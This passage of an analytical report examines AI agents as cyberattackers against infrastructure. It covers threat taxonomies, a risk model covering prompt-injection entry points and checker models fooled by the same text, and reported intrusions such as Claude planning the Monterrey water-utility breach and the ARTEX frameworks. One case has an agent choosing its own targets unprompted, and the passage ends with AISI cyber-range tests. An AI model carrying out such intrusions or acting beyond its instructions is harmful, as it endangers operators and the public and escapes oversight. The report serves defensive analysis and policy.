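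Threat lists for agents also omit much of the AI that plants use. The registry marked 36 incidents as outside OWASP's scope, mostly failures of perception or planning in systems without generative AI. Truong-Le and colleagues exclude adversarial examples that don't cause an agent to act. NIST's taxonomy covers attacks on predictive models at length, so a power company that uses AI to detect faults would need it alongside any list for agents.

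The lists leave out some attacks. *aiAuthZ* (2026) compares known attacks on agents with three public taxonomies, including OWASP's older list for language models, and finds that none covers tampering with records or falsely denying an action. The agencies' accountability category comes closer, but it mostly covers confusing logs rather than forged ones. The agencies also say that ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, focuses on language models and may miss attacks unique to agents. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026), however, rates ATLAS's coverage of prompt injection that spreads between agents as strong.

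Where the schemes agree, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they are not independent. Apostol Vassilev, lead author of NIST's taxonomy, and his co-author Hyrum Anderson of Cisco both sat on OWASP's expert review board. The six agencies also recommend OWASP's work for threat modelling.

### Whether every added component raises the risk

Every added component gives an agent another entry point, as the agencies claim, but the risk also depends on how easily attackers can get in at each point and how much damage they can do from there. If attacks are rare, the expected loss in a year is roughly

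*L* = *p*₁*d*₁ + *p*₂*d*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*d*ₙ,

where *n* is the number of entry points, *p*ᵢ is the yearly chance that an attacker gets in through point *i*, and *d*ᵢ is the damage that follows.

The three can differ, as this example with invented figures shows. Suppose attackers have a 2% chance a year of hijacking an agent that sorts suppliers' emails, and could do £20,000 of damage if they succeed. The expected loss is £400 a year. A weather feed with a 0.1% chance of compromise a year and the same potential damage adds an entry point but only £20 of expected annual loss.

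If the email agent has a payment tool instead of the weather feed, anyone who hijacks the agent can steal £1 million. The tool has the same 0.1% chance of compromise as the feed, but the expected loss rises to £21,000. Only £1,000 of that comes from attacks through the tool. The other £20,000 comes from attacks through email, which is no easier to attack than before but now gives a hijacker access to the payment tool.

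Adding a checking program that stops 90% of fraudulent payments reduces the expected loss to £3,100. This pessimistically assumes that attackers have a 0.1% chance of compromising the checker and can then steal the full £1 million. Fraud that the checker misses accounts for £2,100 of the expected loss, and the risk of the checker being compromised accounts for the other £1,000.

| Agent | Entry points | Expected yearly loss |
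|---|---|---|
| Email only | 1 | £400 |
| Email and weather feed | 2 | £420 |
| Email and payment tool | 2 | £21,000 |
| Email, payment tool and checker | 3 | £3,100 |

The checker would do more harm than good only if its own chance of compromise were above about 1.9% a year. But it could easily be less useful than this. If it ran on the same model as the agent, text that fooled the agent might fool the checker too. Vassilev and colleagues raise this problem with using language models to monitor each other. A checker that stopped only 10% of fraudulent payments would leave the loss at £19,900.

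The agencies recommend adding monitors and a second agent to check the first one's tasks, so they can't mean that every addition makes an agent less safe. Their claim is a good reason to examine each new component, but it gives little help in deciding which ones to refuse.

Combinations of components can matter more than any single one. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) draws on the programmer Simon Willison's idea of a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instructions, collect the data and send it out. Removing any one of them prevents this kind of theft, but not other kinds of harm. An agent that controlled a pump could do physical damage after reading a hostile message, even if it had no private data and no way to send anything out.

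The formula is also limited because it treats each entry point separately. An operator who added up the risks of the parts would miss failures that arise from interactions between agents. In the agencies' structural example, agents fail in this way, starting from a flaw that no attacker put there.

### When an agent replaces a person or a program

An agent often takes over a job from a person or program that attackers could also target. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (Koch, 2026) lists helpdesk password resets and approval procedures among the weak processes that attackers can exploit. A criminal can telephone a purchasing clerk, pretend to be a director and ask for an urgent payment. The clerk may also be tired or open to a bribe, and may have far more access than the job requires. An agent with tight permissions could be safer than the clerk.

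The agent replaces the old risk only if the company withdraws the clerk's access. A utility may have good reason to keep that access, so that staff can take over when the agent fails, as staff at Ukrainian electricity companies did by hand after the 2015 cyberattack. If it does, the agent adds to the old risk.

A lower error rate can also be misleading. If a clerk falls for one fraudulent invoice in 100 and an agent for one in 1,000, the agent looks ten times safer. But an attacker who finds wording that deceives the agent may be able to reuse that wording on the same agent and at other companies that run the same model, whereas a story that fools one clerk may fail with the next. The taxonomies don't help with this comparison because they list what can go wrong with an agent, not how often the same thing goes wrong with people. An operator would have to start from its own records of fraud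 and mistakes.

Replacing an ordinary program with an agent is harder to justify on security grounds. A program that orders new filters whenever stock falls below ten can't obey instructions hidden in an email, because it doesn't interpret text. ASD's ACSC accepts that other ways of handling repetitive work may carry less risk than an agent. An agent might still be safer than an old program that runs with full administrator privileges, but most of the improvement would come from tighter permissions, which the company could have applied to the old program.

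## Reports of intrusions carried out with AI

In 2026, attackers used AI agents to break into banks, energy companies, government agencies and at least one water utility. They mostly stole data and passwords, using methods that security staff already knew. AI let them work faster and attack more targets at once. No public report up to early December describes an AI agent disrupting a physical process. Nobody has published a count of the attacks, and in many of them it is hard to tell how much of the work AI did.

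### The water utility in Monterrey

The best-documented attack on an infrastructure operator took place in January 2026 at the water and drainage utility serving Monterrey, in northern Mexico. It was part of a larger campaign against nine federal, state and municipal bodies between December 2025 and February 2026. The security company Gambit found that the unknown attackers had stolen hundreds of millions of citizen records and compromised thousands of servers (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026).

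In late February, Gambit's researchers recovered a large collection of material from the campaign. They asked Dragos, an industrial security firm, to help with the part that concerned the utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 artefacts, most of them malicious scripts written by AI. Investigators seldom have such direct evidence, because a script written by AI can look just like a person's work when it is found on a victim's computer. In this case, Dragos could tell which model had done which task.

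The attackers set the tasks. Claude, Anthropic's model, planned the intrusion and did most of the technical work, writing attack tools, testing them and fixing them when they failed. OpenAI's GPT models processed the data that came back and organised it in Spanish. Gambit found that the attackers had broken into several of the Mexican organisations manually, and Dragos's account of Claude's work at the utility begins when the attackers were already in the office network.

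Claude wrote a 17,000-line program with 49 modules for tasks such as collecting passwords and moving between machines. The whole program was based on published techniques. A separate program for controlling the compromised machines went from a basic version to a fully working one within two days. Dragos estimates that AI cut the time needed to build tools from days or weeks to hours.

The attackers had asked Claude to explore the office network and had shown no interest in control equipment. Claude found a server that passed data between the utility's operational technology (OT) and its office systems and let staff monitor and control equipment through an internal web page. It identified the server as a link to the OT and rated it a valuable target. It then studied the manufacturer's documentation, compiled a list of likely passwords and tried them automatically in large numbers. None worked,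 and Dragos found no sign that the attackers got into the OT by another route.

The language model's recognition of the server is not very surprising, because manufacturers describe such products in public manuals and developers train models on that kind of text. An industrial engineer would also have known at once what the server was for, but these attackers showed no real knowledge of industrial systems and might have overlooked it. Dragos concludes that AI makes OT more visible to intruders who are already inside an office network.

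Ari Ben Am of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, went further, telling Cybersecurity Dive that attackers no longer need specialised knowledge of industrial control systems. The Monterrey case doesn't support so strong a claim. Claude identified the right server, but the attackers failed at the login page and never had to operate any equipment. They were still in the first stage of Assante and Lee's two-stage account of attacks on control systems, and engineering knowledge matters most in the second.

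Dragos found nothing new in the techniques and judged that current models gave attackers no new abilities against control systems, but did help them work faster. Claude identified the OT link within hours of gaining access to the office network, and Dragos believes a manual operation would typically have taken considerably longer. This is an experienced firm's judgement, since nobody ran the same intrusion without AI to measure the difference. Controlled tests can compare attacks with and without AI.

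The files that AI produced are good evidence of what it did, but work that the attackers did by hand may have left fewer traces, so AI's share could look larger than it was. Dragos's business could also have biased its account, because it sells monitoring for industrial networks and benefits from advising operators that they can no longer rely on prevention alone. However, Dragos also called some public discussion of autonomous attacks on infrastructure hype, which it would be unlikely to do if it only wanted to frighten customers.

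Analysts at WaterISAC, the American water sector's centre for sharing security information, agreed in *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026) that the attackers had used no new methods. They described AI-enabled attacks as "not yet autonomous or highly sophisticated", but expected AI to enable more people to target OT. They wrote this in May, two months before the release of the tool that dominated the autumn's attacks.

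### The espionage campaign of 2025

Before the Monterrey case, as Cybersecurity Dive noted, Anthropic had warned of an espionage campaign from September 2025. Its report that November attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which had used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group broke into a small number of them.

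Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work, while people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion. The percentage is a poor measure of how much the people mattered, because an agent may carry out thousands of small steps after a person makes one decision about whom to attack. Claude made mistakes that people had to catch, such as reporting passwords that did not work.

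The two cases differ in how closely people directed the model. The espionage group built a system that let Claude carry out long sequences of steps by itself, whereas the attackers in Mexico worked with it through a series of requests and answers. The cases also differ in who could check the evidence. Anthropic was best placed to describe the espionage because it could see what its own model had done, but it published few technical details that outsiders could use to confirm its account. Two separate security companies examined the material from Mexico.

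In both cases the attackers depended on an American company's service, and Anthropic was able to close the espionage group's accounts, but the attackers of late 2026 had more AI systems to choose from.

### ARTEX and the other frameworks

Many of the later attacks involved ARTEX, a framework that uses AI agents to attack computer systems. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), a developer put it on GitHub, a code-sharing site, in July 2026. He said he intended it for penetration testing, in which an organisation allows testers to attack its systems to find weaknesses. Attackers were using it by August.

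A user describes a goal in ordinary language, and ARTEX turns it into commands for specialised agents. These agents can look for weaknesses, break in, gain wider permissions and copy data, with little human help after the start. ARTEX has no built-in AI model, so the user must connect one. It works with Claude and GPT, but Chinese models, above all DeepSeek's Flash family, were more common on the attackers' installations that analysts examined. The FBI attributed this to the models' ability, fairly low cost and lack of observable safeguards.

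Many of DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so attackers can run their own copies. Some attackers avoided paying for models. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) reports that Amazon found Chinese-linked groups stealing customers' credentials for AI models, then using those credentials to run agents that searched for more.

The developer removed ARTEX from GitHub on 8 October after reports of abuse. By then other people had copied and modified it, and a commercial version was on sale by November. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) reports that 8,427 ARTEX control pages were exposed to the internet between June and late November, and that 7,596 of them first appeared after the removal. Taking down the original therefore did not stop the tool from spreading. Researchers and legitimate testers run some of these pages, so not all of them belong to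 attackers.

Besides ARTEX, CISA has seen attackers use the frameworks Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike and Cyber Strike AI. *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reports that Google found Cairn in intrusions at American aerospace companies, and that Amazon found Chinese hackers had used it to break into several Asian universities. According to Amazon, the attackers may have used Cairn to discover a previously unknown flaw at the universities. That would be an exception to the general finding that the frameworks exploit only known weaknesses.

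### The official warnings

In *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks*, an alert published on 30 November 2026, CISA reported that it had seen and responded to "numerous incidents" at federal civilian agencies, at state, local, tribal and territorial governments, and at critical infrastructure organisations. According to the alert, agentic offensive frameworks had let attackers attack more organisations, faster and by more routes, but had not changed attackers' methods or the weaknesses they looked for.

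CISA describes the frameworks as using "super intelligence (SI) agents", but the agents run on ordinary commercial and open-weight language models. US agencies now write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" because an executive order from the Trump administration requires it (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*).

The same wording appears in the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a notice of 5 December. The bureau warned that since at least October, attackers had been running AI-enabled campaigns against organisations around the world in several critical infrastructure sectors, "including government and law enforcement". American officials count government itself as critical infrastructure, so an attack on a police database would fit the description as well as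 an attack on a power company. The FBI's more specific November notice listed finance, energy, health care and telecommunications among the sectors that ARTEX users had targeted, but did not list water or transport.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described the same pattern on 24 November, reporting "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The NCSC found that the attacks exploited no new weaknesses and that the agents' tools offered nothing a typical attacker could not already get. It attributed the growth largely to the wide availability of the frameworks, and to cheap, capable open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

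Three weeks earlier, British officials had pointed to a surge in the number of software flaws that vendors were finding and fixing, but experts had not yet seen attackers exploiting flaws at a correspondingly higher rate, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). This account and the later one could both be correct. Reports of attacks in September and October may have taken time to reach the centre, or existing attackers may have switched to AI tools, which would increase the number of AI-assisted attacks without increasing the total.

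### Who was hit

The public record is most detailed for finance. According to the FBI, criminals used ARTEX against South Korean financial institutions and took personal information about roughly 67,000 people. *Financially motivated threat cluster uses AI-enabled tools against banking sector* (Jones, 2026) describes how Storm-3358, Microsoft's name for a group based in Cambodia, began using ARTEX in October alongside conventional hacking tools against banks and other companies in South-East Asia and elsewhere. It also reports attacks on dozens of Japanese companies. These attacks were thefts or attempts to gain lasting access, and nothing in the reports suggests that payments stopped.

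Another group, Storm-0940, had broken into organisations in energy, government, aerospace, defence, finance, manufacturing and technology since September, according to *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026). Microsoft regards the group as aligned with the Chinese government, and said it collected passwords and data from the cloud systems it broke into. A cloud account at an energy company may hold engineering documents that would help in preparing an attack on a plant, but it usually does not give direct access to the plant's controls.

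Storm-0940 also attacked ConnectWise, whose software other companies use to manage their IT. The group stole credentials for ConnectWise's backup service, which it could use to try to enter the systems of customers who had installed the service. One compromised supplier thus exposed thousands of customers to attack, and this kind of shared dependence worries financial authorities. It is less clear how many customers' systems the attackers got into. According to one version of the FBI's November notice, the compromise enabled access to more than 2,250 customer accounts. JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), published six days after the notice, reprints a version in which the compromise led only to "attempted sign-ins" at that number of accounts. The FBI presumably corrected its wording, so anyone who quotes the first version may be counting failed attempts as break-ins.

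Many of the other reported targets are government agencies. American officials told *The New York Times* that hackers with ties to China had most likely used ARTEX in recent breaches at the CIA (Constantin, 2026, *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems*). Some officials and experts thought such hackers had probably also attacked the Agriculture Department and the FBI's National Crime Information Center. It was unclear how serious the breaches were. ARTEX was reportedly also used in a breach at the European Commission.

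Greig's article on the CISA alert lists recent breaches at the US departments of Defense, Treasury, Transportation and Justice, and at the federal courts. They happened during the same wave, but the timing alone does not show that the attackers used AI. People also wrongly blamed hackers for some disruptions. In November, widespread outages affected Microsoft's platforms and several federal agencies, but Skinner reported that officials attributed most of them to technical faults.

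### Speed and scale

The agencies' finding that attackers are using old methods is only partly reassuring, because agents could let attackers use those methods against many more targets. Suppose a criminal group working by hand attacks 50 companies a month and gets into 4% of them, or two companies. If it uses agents to attack 1,000 companies a month, it gets into 20, even if its success rate falls to 2%.

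Most of the attempts in Storm-0940's campaign failed, according to Microsoft, but the group still gained lasting access with high-level permissions at many organisations. In several cases it obtained these permissions less than three hours after first targeting the organisation.

An intrusion that takes only three hours can finish before a small operator notices it. If a water company's staff watch for security alerts only from nine to five on weekdays, its systems go unwatched for 16 hours on each of four nights and for 64 hours over the weekend. A three-hour intrusion would finish unseen if it started during one of these gaps with at least three hours left. Those starting times make up 4 × 13 + 61 = 113 of the week's 168 hours, so an intrusion that began at a random time would have a 67% chance of finishing unseen. An intrusion that took three days would always overlap with working hours.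 Many small operators have similar gaps. An executive at the security company ColorTokens said that a rural hospital or water utility may have a handful of IT staff and nobody watching overnight (Zurier, 2026, *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*).

The three-hour figure is less well supported than its repetition suggests. Microsoft published it in October. The FBI's notice gives the same figure, with a footnote to outside research. The notice uses the same footnote for its account of the ConnectWise attack, so the source is probably Microsoft. Canadian officials have also described incidents that took under three hours. They said they had dealt with these themselves, so the incidents are separate evidence unless Microsoft had already reported some of them. All of these are fast cases that investigators chose to mention, and nobody has published the typical time or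 how long similar intrusions took before AI.

Attackers who use AI for speed give up some stealth. *Microsoft* (Greig, 2026), a news article on the company's research, reports that ARTEX sends out a great deal of unusual traffic and does not try to hide by default. Joe Lin, who runs Twenty, an American company that develops offensive cyber tools, told the news site Nextgov/FCW that users of such tools give up depth as well as stealth. An attack on a physical process needs depth. The intruders who blacked out parts of Ukraine in 2015 spent more than six months inside the electricity companies, and an agent that sets off alarms in the first hour would struggle to stay that long in a monitored network.

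### What the agents did and what people did

Attackers most often used the agents to search for exposed systems, test passwords and break into web applications. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups that used the framework to speed up these parts of their existing work. Some of the six are Chinese or North Korean state groups. One is Salt Typhoon, which US agencies hold responsible for breaches at American telecommunications companies in 2024. These groups were already skilled without AI, so their use of ARTEX is little evidence of whether it can turn a beginner into a capable attacker.

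In a November notice, the FBI warned that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex operations against many targets simultaneously. The Monterrey attackers, who lacked industrial knowledge, are one example of AI filling a gap in skills. But the publicly identified ARTEX users are mostly established groups. These groups may be the main users, or they may be easier to recognise because Microsoft already tracks them, while an attack by an unknown beginner would go unsolved.

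According to ThreatRoundup, people generally still chose the targets, set the goals and supervised the agents. They also combined the agents' work with their own. The Cambodian group used conventional tools in the same attacks. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing the NCSC's statement, that some incidents in Britain gave attackers a foothold that either agents or people could use later.

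In at least one case an agent chose its own targets. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* describes an analysis published on 30 July by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. A Chinese-speaking attacker sent a single instruction through a messaging app to an agent running on a DeepSeek model. Without being told to, the agent compared known software flaws by severity and by how many people used the affected product, then picked one to exploit.

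The researchers learned so much because the agent accidentally exposed its own files on the internet. A person might have made the same mistake, but someone watching the agent could have corrected it. The case shows that attackers can let a model choose targets, but not that doing so gets good results. An agent that selects targets by the popularity of their software would also be poorly suited to attacking a particular power company, though it might hit one by accident.

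### How investigators know that AI was involved

At Monterrey, investigators had the scripts that the models wrote. In most of the later cases, investigators had to work from the intruder's behavior. The FBI looks for decisions made faster than a person could make them, quick changes to failed requests, and immediate use of newly found passwords. Some ARTEX traffic contains the tool's name, though users can change it.

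Speed alone is weak evidence of an AI agent, because criminals have used simple programs to guess passwords quickly for decades. In the ConnectWise attack, Microsoft recorded 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute and more than 111,000 failures on 11 October. Nearly 98% of the activity consisted of responses from accounts that had already locked. A basic script could produce numbers like these, and a skilled person would probably have stopped sooner. Adaptation is stronger evidence. When a program reads an error, changes its approach and moves on to a different kind of attack within seconds, it does something older scripts could do only where a programmer had planned for it.

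Identifying the people behind the agents is also difficult. Microsoft linked the ConnectWise attack to Storm-0940 by matching internet addresses that ConnectWise had published with addresses from its own investigations. The match is useful evidence, but the FBI warns that cloud companies reassign addresses, so one that an attacker used in October may belong to somebody harmless in December. Attribution is even harder when Chinese spies, North Korean groups and Cambodian criminals all use copies of the same software, because the traces it leaves do little to show which of them was responsible. Intelligence agencies may have other evidence about the breaches at the CIA and FBI, but even there officials said only that Chinese-linked hackers were most likely responsible.

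Many of the findings come from companies that sell security. Four days after Microsoft's report on ARTEX, *Defending against ARTEX with Microsoft Perception* (Pulapaka, 2026) presented one of the company's products as a defence against it. This doesn't make the report wrong. Microsoft runs the cloud services that many of the victims used and can see sign-in records that few others can. Its finding that ARTEX introduces no new techniques also does little to promote the product. But customers and outside researchers can't check most of Microsoft's evidence, and a company has more reason to publicise dramatic cases than dull ones. Darren Guccione, who runs the security company Keeper, complained to Zurier that the industry tends to chase simple fixes by selling AI as the only answer to AI.

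### Counting the attacks

CISA's "numerous" could mean a dozen incidents or several hundred. A spokesperson declined to tell Greig how many federal agencies had suffered breaches. The FBI's December notice gave no count and named no victims. Withholding such details is reasonable, because naming a utility might attract more attackers and operators may report less if they expect publicity. But without them, outsiders can't work out what proportion of incidents involved infrastructure, whether any reached OT, or whether the numbers are still rising.

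Greig reported that firms that help companies recover from attacks told Reuters at the end of November that they had seen between 30% and 100% more breaches over the previous month than a year earlier. This suggests that attacks increased overall, but the firms did not separate the cases that involved AI, and a firm that had gained clients would see more breaches even if the total number had not risen.

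The five warnings share several sources, so the agreement between governments is also weaker confirmation than five independent observations would be. CISA's alert refers readers to the FBI's notice, the British and Canadian statements and the research by Google and Microsoft, and Canada's cyber centre contributed to the alert. The FBI relies on companies' research for several of its main figures. The agencies also have their own cases, so the warnings do more than repeat one another.

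### Physical disruption

None of these accounts describes an agent that cut off power, stopped a pump or interfered with a train. The attackers at Monterrey tried to enter the operational technology (OT) and failed. The FBI's notices describe ARTEX attacks as starting with a search of the target and ending with the theft of its data. Dragos wrote in May that it had not seen AI agents compromise and disrupt infrastructure. That statement predates ARTEX and doesn't cover the autumn, but the later warnings mention no such case either.

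ConnectWise had to shut down several of its computer services after Microsoft and other companies warned of the attack, and some of the British incidents caused downtime, according to Faisal. The ConnectWise shutdown resembles the precautionary one at Colonial Pipeline, but no public report yet describes an AI-assisted intrusion that led an operator to halt a fuel or water supply.

The absence of a known case is some evidence that such attacks are rare or have not happened. Customers notice a blackout, and investigators would look hard for its cause. Smaller effects are easier to miss, because many plants keep few records and an operator might blame a brief failure on faulty equipment. CISA has not disclosed whether intruders reached control systems in any of the infrastructure incidents it handled. According to the NCSC's *Cyber chief*, the head of Britain's cyber centre expects AI-powered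 attacks on the country's critical infrastructure within two years, but this forecast is not evidence that any have happened.

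## Controlled tests of AI agents as attackers

Investigators of a real intrusion can seldom tell how far the AI would have got without human help. Researchers can find out by letting an agent run alone on a cyber range. On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published its newest test of this kind, in which two OpenAI models took over a well-protected simulated company network on their own. A year earlier, no model had finished even AISI's easier ranges. Tests on industrial equipment are fewer and harder to check, and most come from security companies.

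### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's first range, The Last Ones, imitates an attack on a company's office network. It has about 20 machines in four sub-networks, and the attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control. The second range, Cooling Tower, is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. In both, the agent starts with access to the network and has to find a chain of weaknesses planted by the designers.

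*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's paper on the two ranges, compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each model could use a limited number of tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write. With a limit of 10 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps of the office attack, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed an average of 9.8.

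The best single run, with a larger budget, completed 22 steps, or 69% of the total. The paper equates this with roughly six of the 14 hours a human expert would need for the whole attack, or 43% of the time. Counting steps therefore overstates the models' progress, because the later steps take longer. AISI has since raised its estimate for the whole attack to 20 hours, so the human times are approximate.

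On Cooling Tower, the most recent of the seven models averaged between 1.2 and 1.4 of the seven steps, and none got past the third step.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It failed on Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the ordinary IT part of that range, so the failure is weak evidence of how well it can attack control equipment. In May, a newer version of the same model completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and became the first to complete Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* notes that a developer can therefore improve attack capability considerably without releasing a new model.

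| Reported in 2026 | Model | Range | Completed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | None |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| July | Kimi K3 | The Last Ones | 1 of 10 |
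| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. A model with a true success rate of 50% would still succeed three or fewer times in ten about 17% of the time, and one with a true rate of only 10% would succeed three or more times about 7% of the time, so small differences in the table mean very little. AISI's first figure for GPT-5.5 was 2 of 10, as Axios reported in *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). The change from no completions by any model to several is much better established than the ranking of the models that succeeded.

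### Larger budgets and newer models

The paper on the two ranges also measured how much a larger budget helps. Progress was log-linear, meaning that each tenfold increase in tokens added about the same number of steps:

steps ≈ *a* + *b* × log₁₀(tokens),

where *a* and *b* differ from model to model. Opus 4.6 went from 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens to about 16 with 100 million, so its *b* was about 6. The paper found no sign of a plateau at that budget. If the line continued, a billion tokens would bring Opus 4.6 to about 22 steps, which is still ten short of the end and would cost ten times as much. A better model is a much cheaper way to finish. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps on 100 million tokens.

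An attacker can buy more tokens without learning anything about hacking, and tokens are cheap. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a 100-million-token run cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The two cheaper models are Chinese and open-weight. DeepSeek V4-Pro did poorly on The Last Ones, but GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released less than seven months earlier.

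Overall, AISI found that leading open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The lag gives defenders some time to prepare before open-weight models, to which nobody can cut off access, have the same abilities.

A test in July suggests that open-weight models gain the attack capabilities of closed models after only a short delay. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot was about to release with open weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind the strongest American models on the cyber range The Last Ones, where it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for those models. But it completed the range in one of ten attempts, about three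 months after Mythos Preview first did so, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. Four closed models had completed the range by then, the best of them in 7 of 10 attempts.

AISI also has a set of shorter tasks that each test one skill. It uses them to estimate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that the model completes 80% of the time. In November 2025, AISI estimated that time horizons were doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, which raised the implied yearly growth from less than threefold to nearly sixfold.

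Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. The size of the gap is hard to establish, because both models solved nearly all of the longest tasks and the tests included no harder ones. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and experts timed themselves on only a little over a third of the whole set. The jump in the spring was not limited to AISI's tests. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* used about fifteen other benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend and GPT-5.5 two or three months ahead.

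### Zero Energy

By the summer, The Last Ones had become too easy to distinguish the best models from one another. AISI built harder ranges, including Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps and a review by the NCSC. Zero Energy imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate domains for office work, administration and research. Despite its name, it contains no power equipment.

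AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) emphasises that this range has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted route to the goal, so the models had to find a route that the designers did not know about. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both did so in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) puts the number of runs for GPT-6.2 Astra at 12. A model with a true success rate of 78% would have only a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12, so GPT-6.2 Astra's true rate on this range is probably above 78%.

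The five hours in the headline were presumably one of the quicker runs. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The agents received a goal but no instructions on how to reach it. They formed and tested hypotheses about how the protected services worked, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

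Irregular, a company that tests AI models, worked with OpenAI on an evaluation that also found a large jump between these generations of OpenAI's models. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

AISI lists many reasons to be cautious about the Zero Energy results. It had switched off the models' safeguards, so an ordinary OpenAI customer would not get the same results. Automated protection ran on the machines, but no person or AI responded to alerts. One standard Windows defence was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest fixes. A mistake in the network's settings also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines.

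Other differences from real networks could make Zero Energy easier or harder to attack. It has no cloud services, which most companies now rely on for logins and security tools. It also has no users to deceive and none of the forgotten old systems that intruders often exploit. A regional water company may have less protection than Zero Energy in some places and more in others. The result supports the claim that good configuration alone no longer guarantees that an AI agent will fail, but it does not show how likely an agent is to succeed against any particular utility.

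### Tests on industrial systems

Cooling Tower is a simulation, so it cannot test whether an agent would cope with the ageing, unreliable equipment in a real plant. Several other groups have tested agents on systems closer to real industrial ones, with varying amounts of human help.

In summer 2025, researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, had Claude imitate known attacks on a detailed model of a water treatment plant. They wanted to help defenders, who can rerun an attack after each change to their defenses to see whether the change works. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* reports the laboratory's estimate that reconstructing an attack took three hours, instead of the several weeks human experts would need. When one of its tools failed, Claude switched to another known method. But the researchers had built tools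 for Claude in advance, and the three hours may not include that work. The figure of several weeks is also an estimate, since nobody timed a team doing the same job without AI.

Frenos, an industrial security company, tested only how well AI models plan attacks. Its researchers gave 10 models information about possible targets, such as the software that monitors water treatment, and asked them to work out the steps to a specified objective. They ran nearly 17,000 tests, of which 2,520 asked for a complete attack plan. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*, reports that three models succeeded in roughly 90% of attempts.

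The other numbers are hard to reconcile with the same article's warning that "top-tier frontier models" are dangerously good at this. Three models that Frenos classed as frontier succeeded in only 17.9% to 31.9% of attempts, compared with 36.2% for the best foreign open-weight model and 5.2% for the best American one. The three leaders may have been in a higher tier than those labelled "frontier", or the lower-scoring models may have refused many of the requests. Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right or repeat the test.

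Writing a plan is also easier than carrying it out. An attacker with a good plan may still face a password that doesn't work or a machine missing from the diagram. At Monterrey, the attack on the control system got no further than a login page. On the other hand, Frenos used fairly simple software to guide the models, and Harry Thomas, its chief technology officer, thought better software would have raised their scores.

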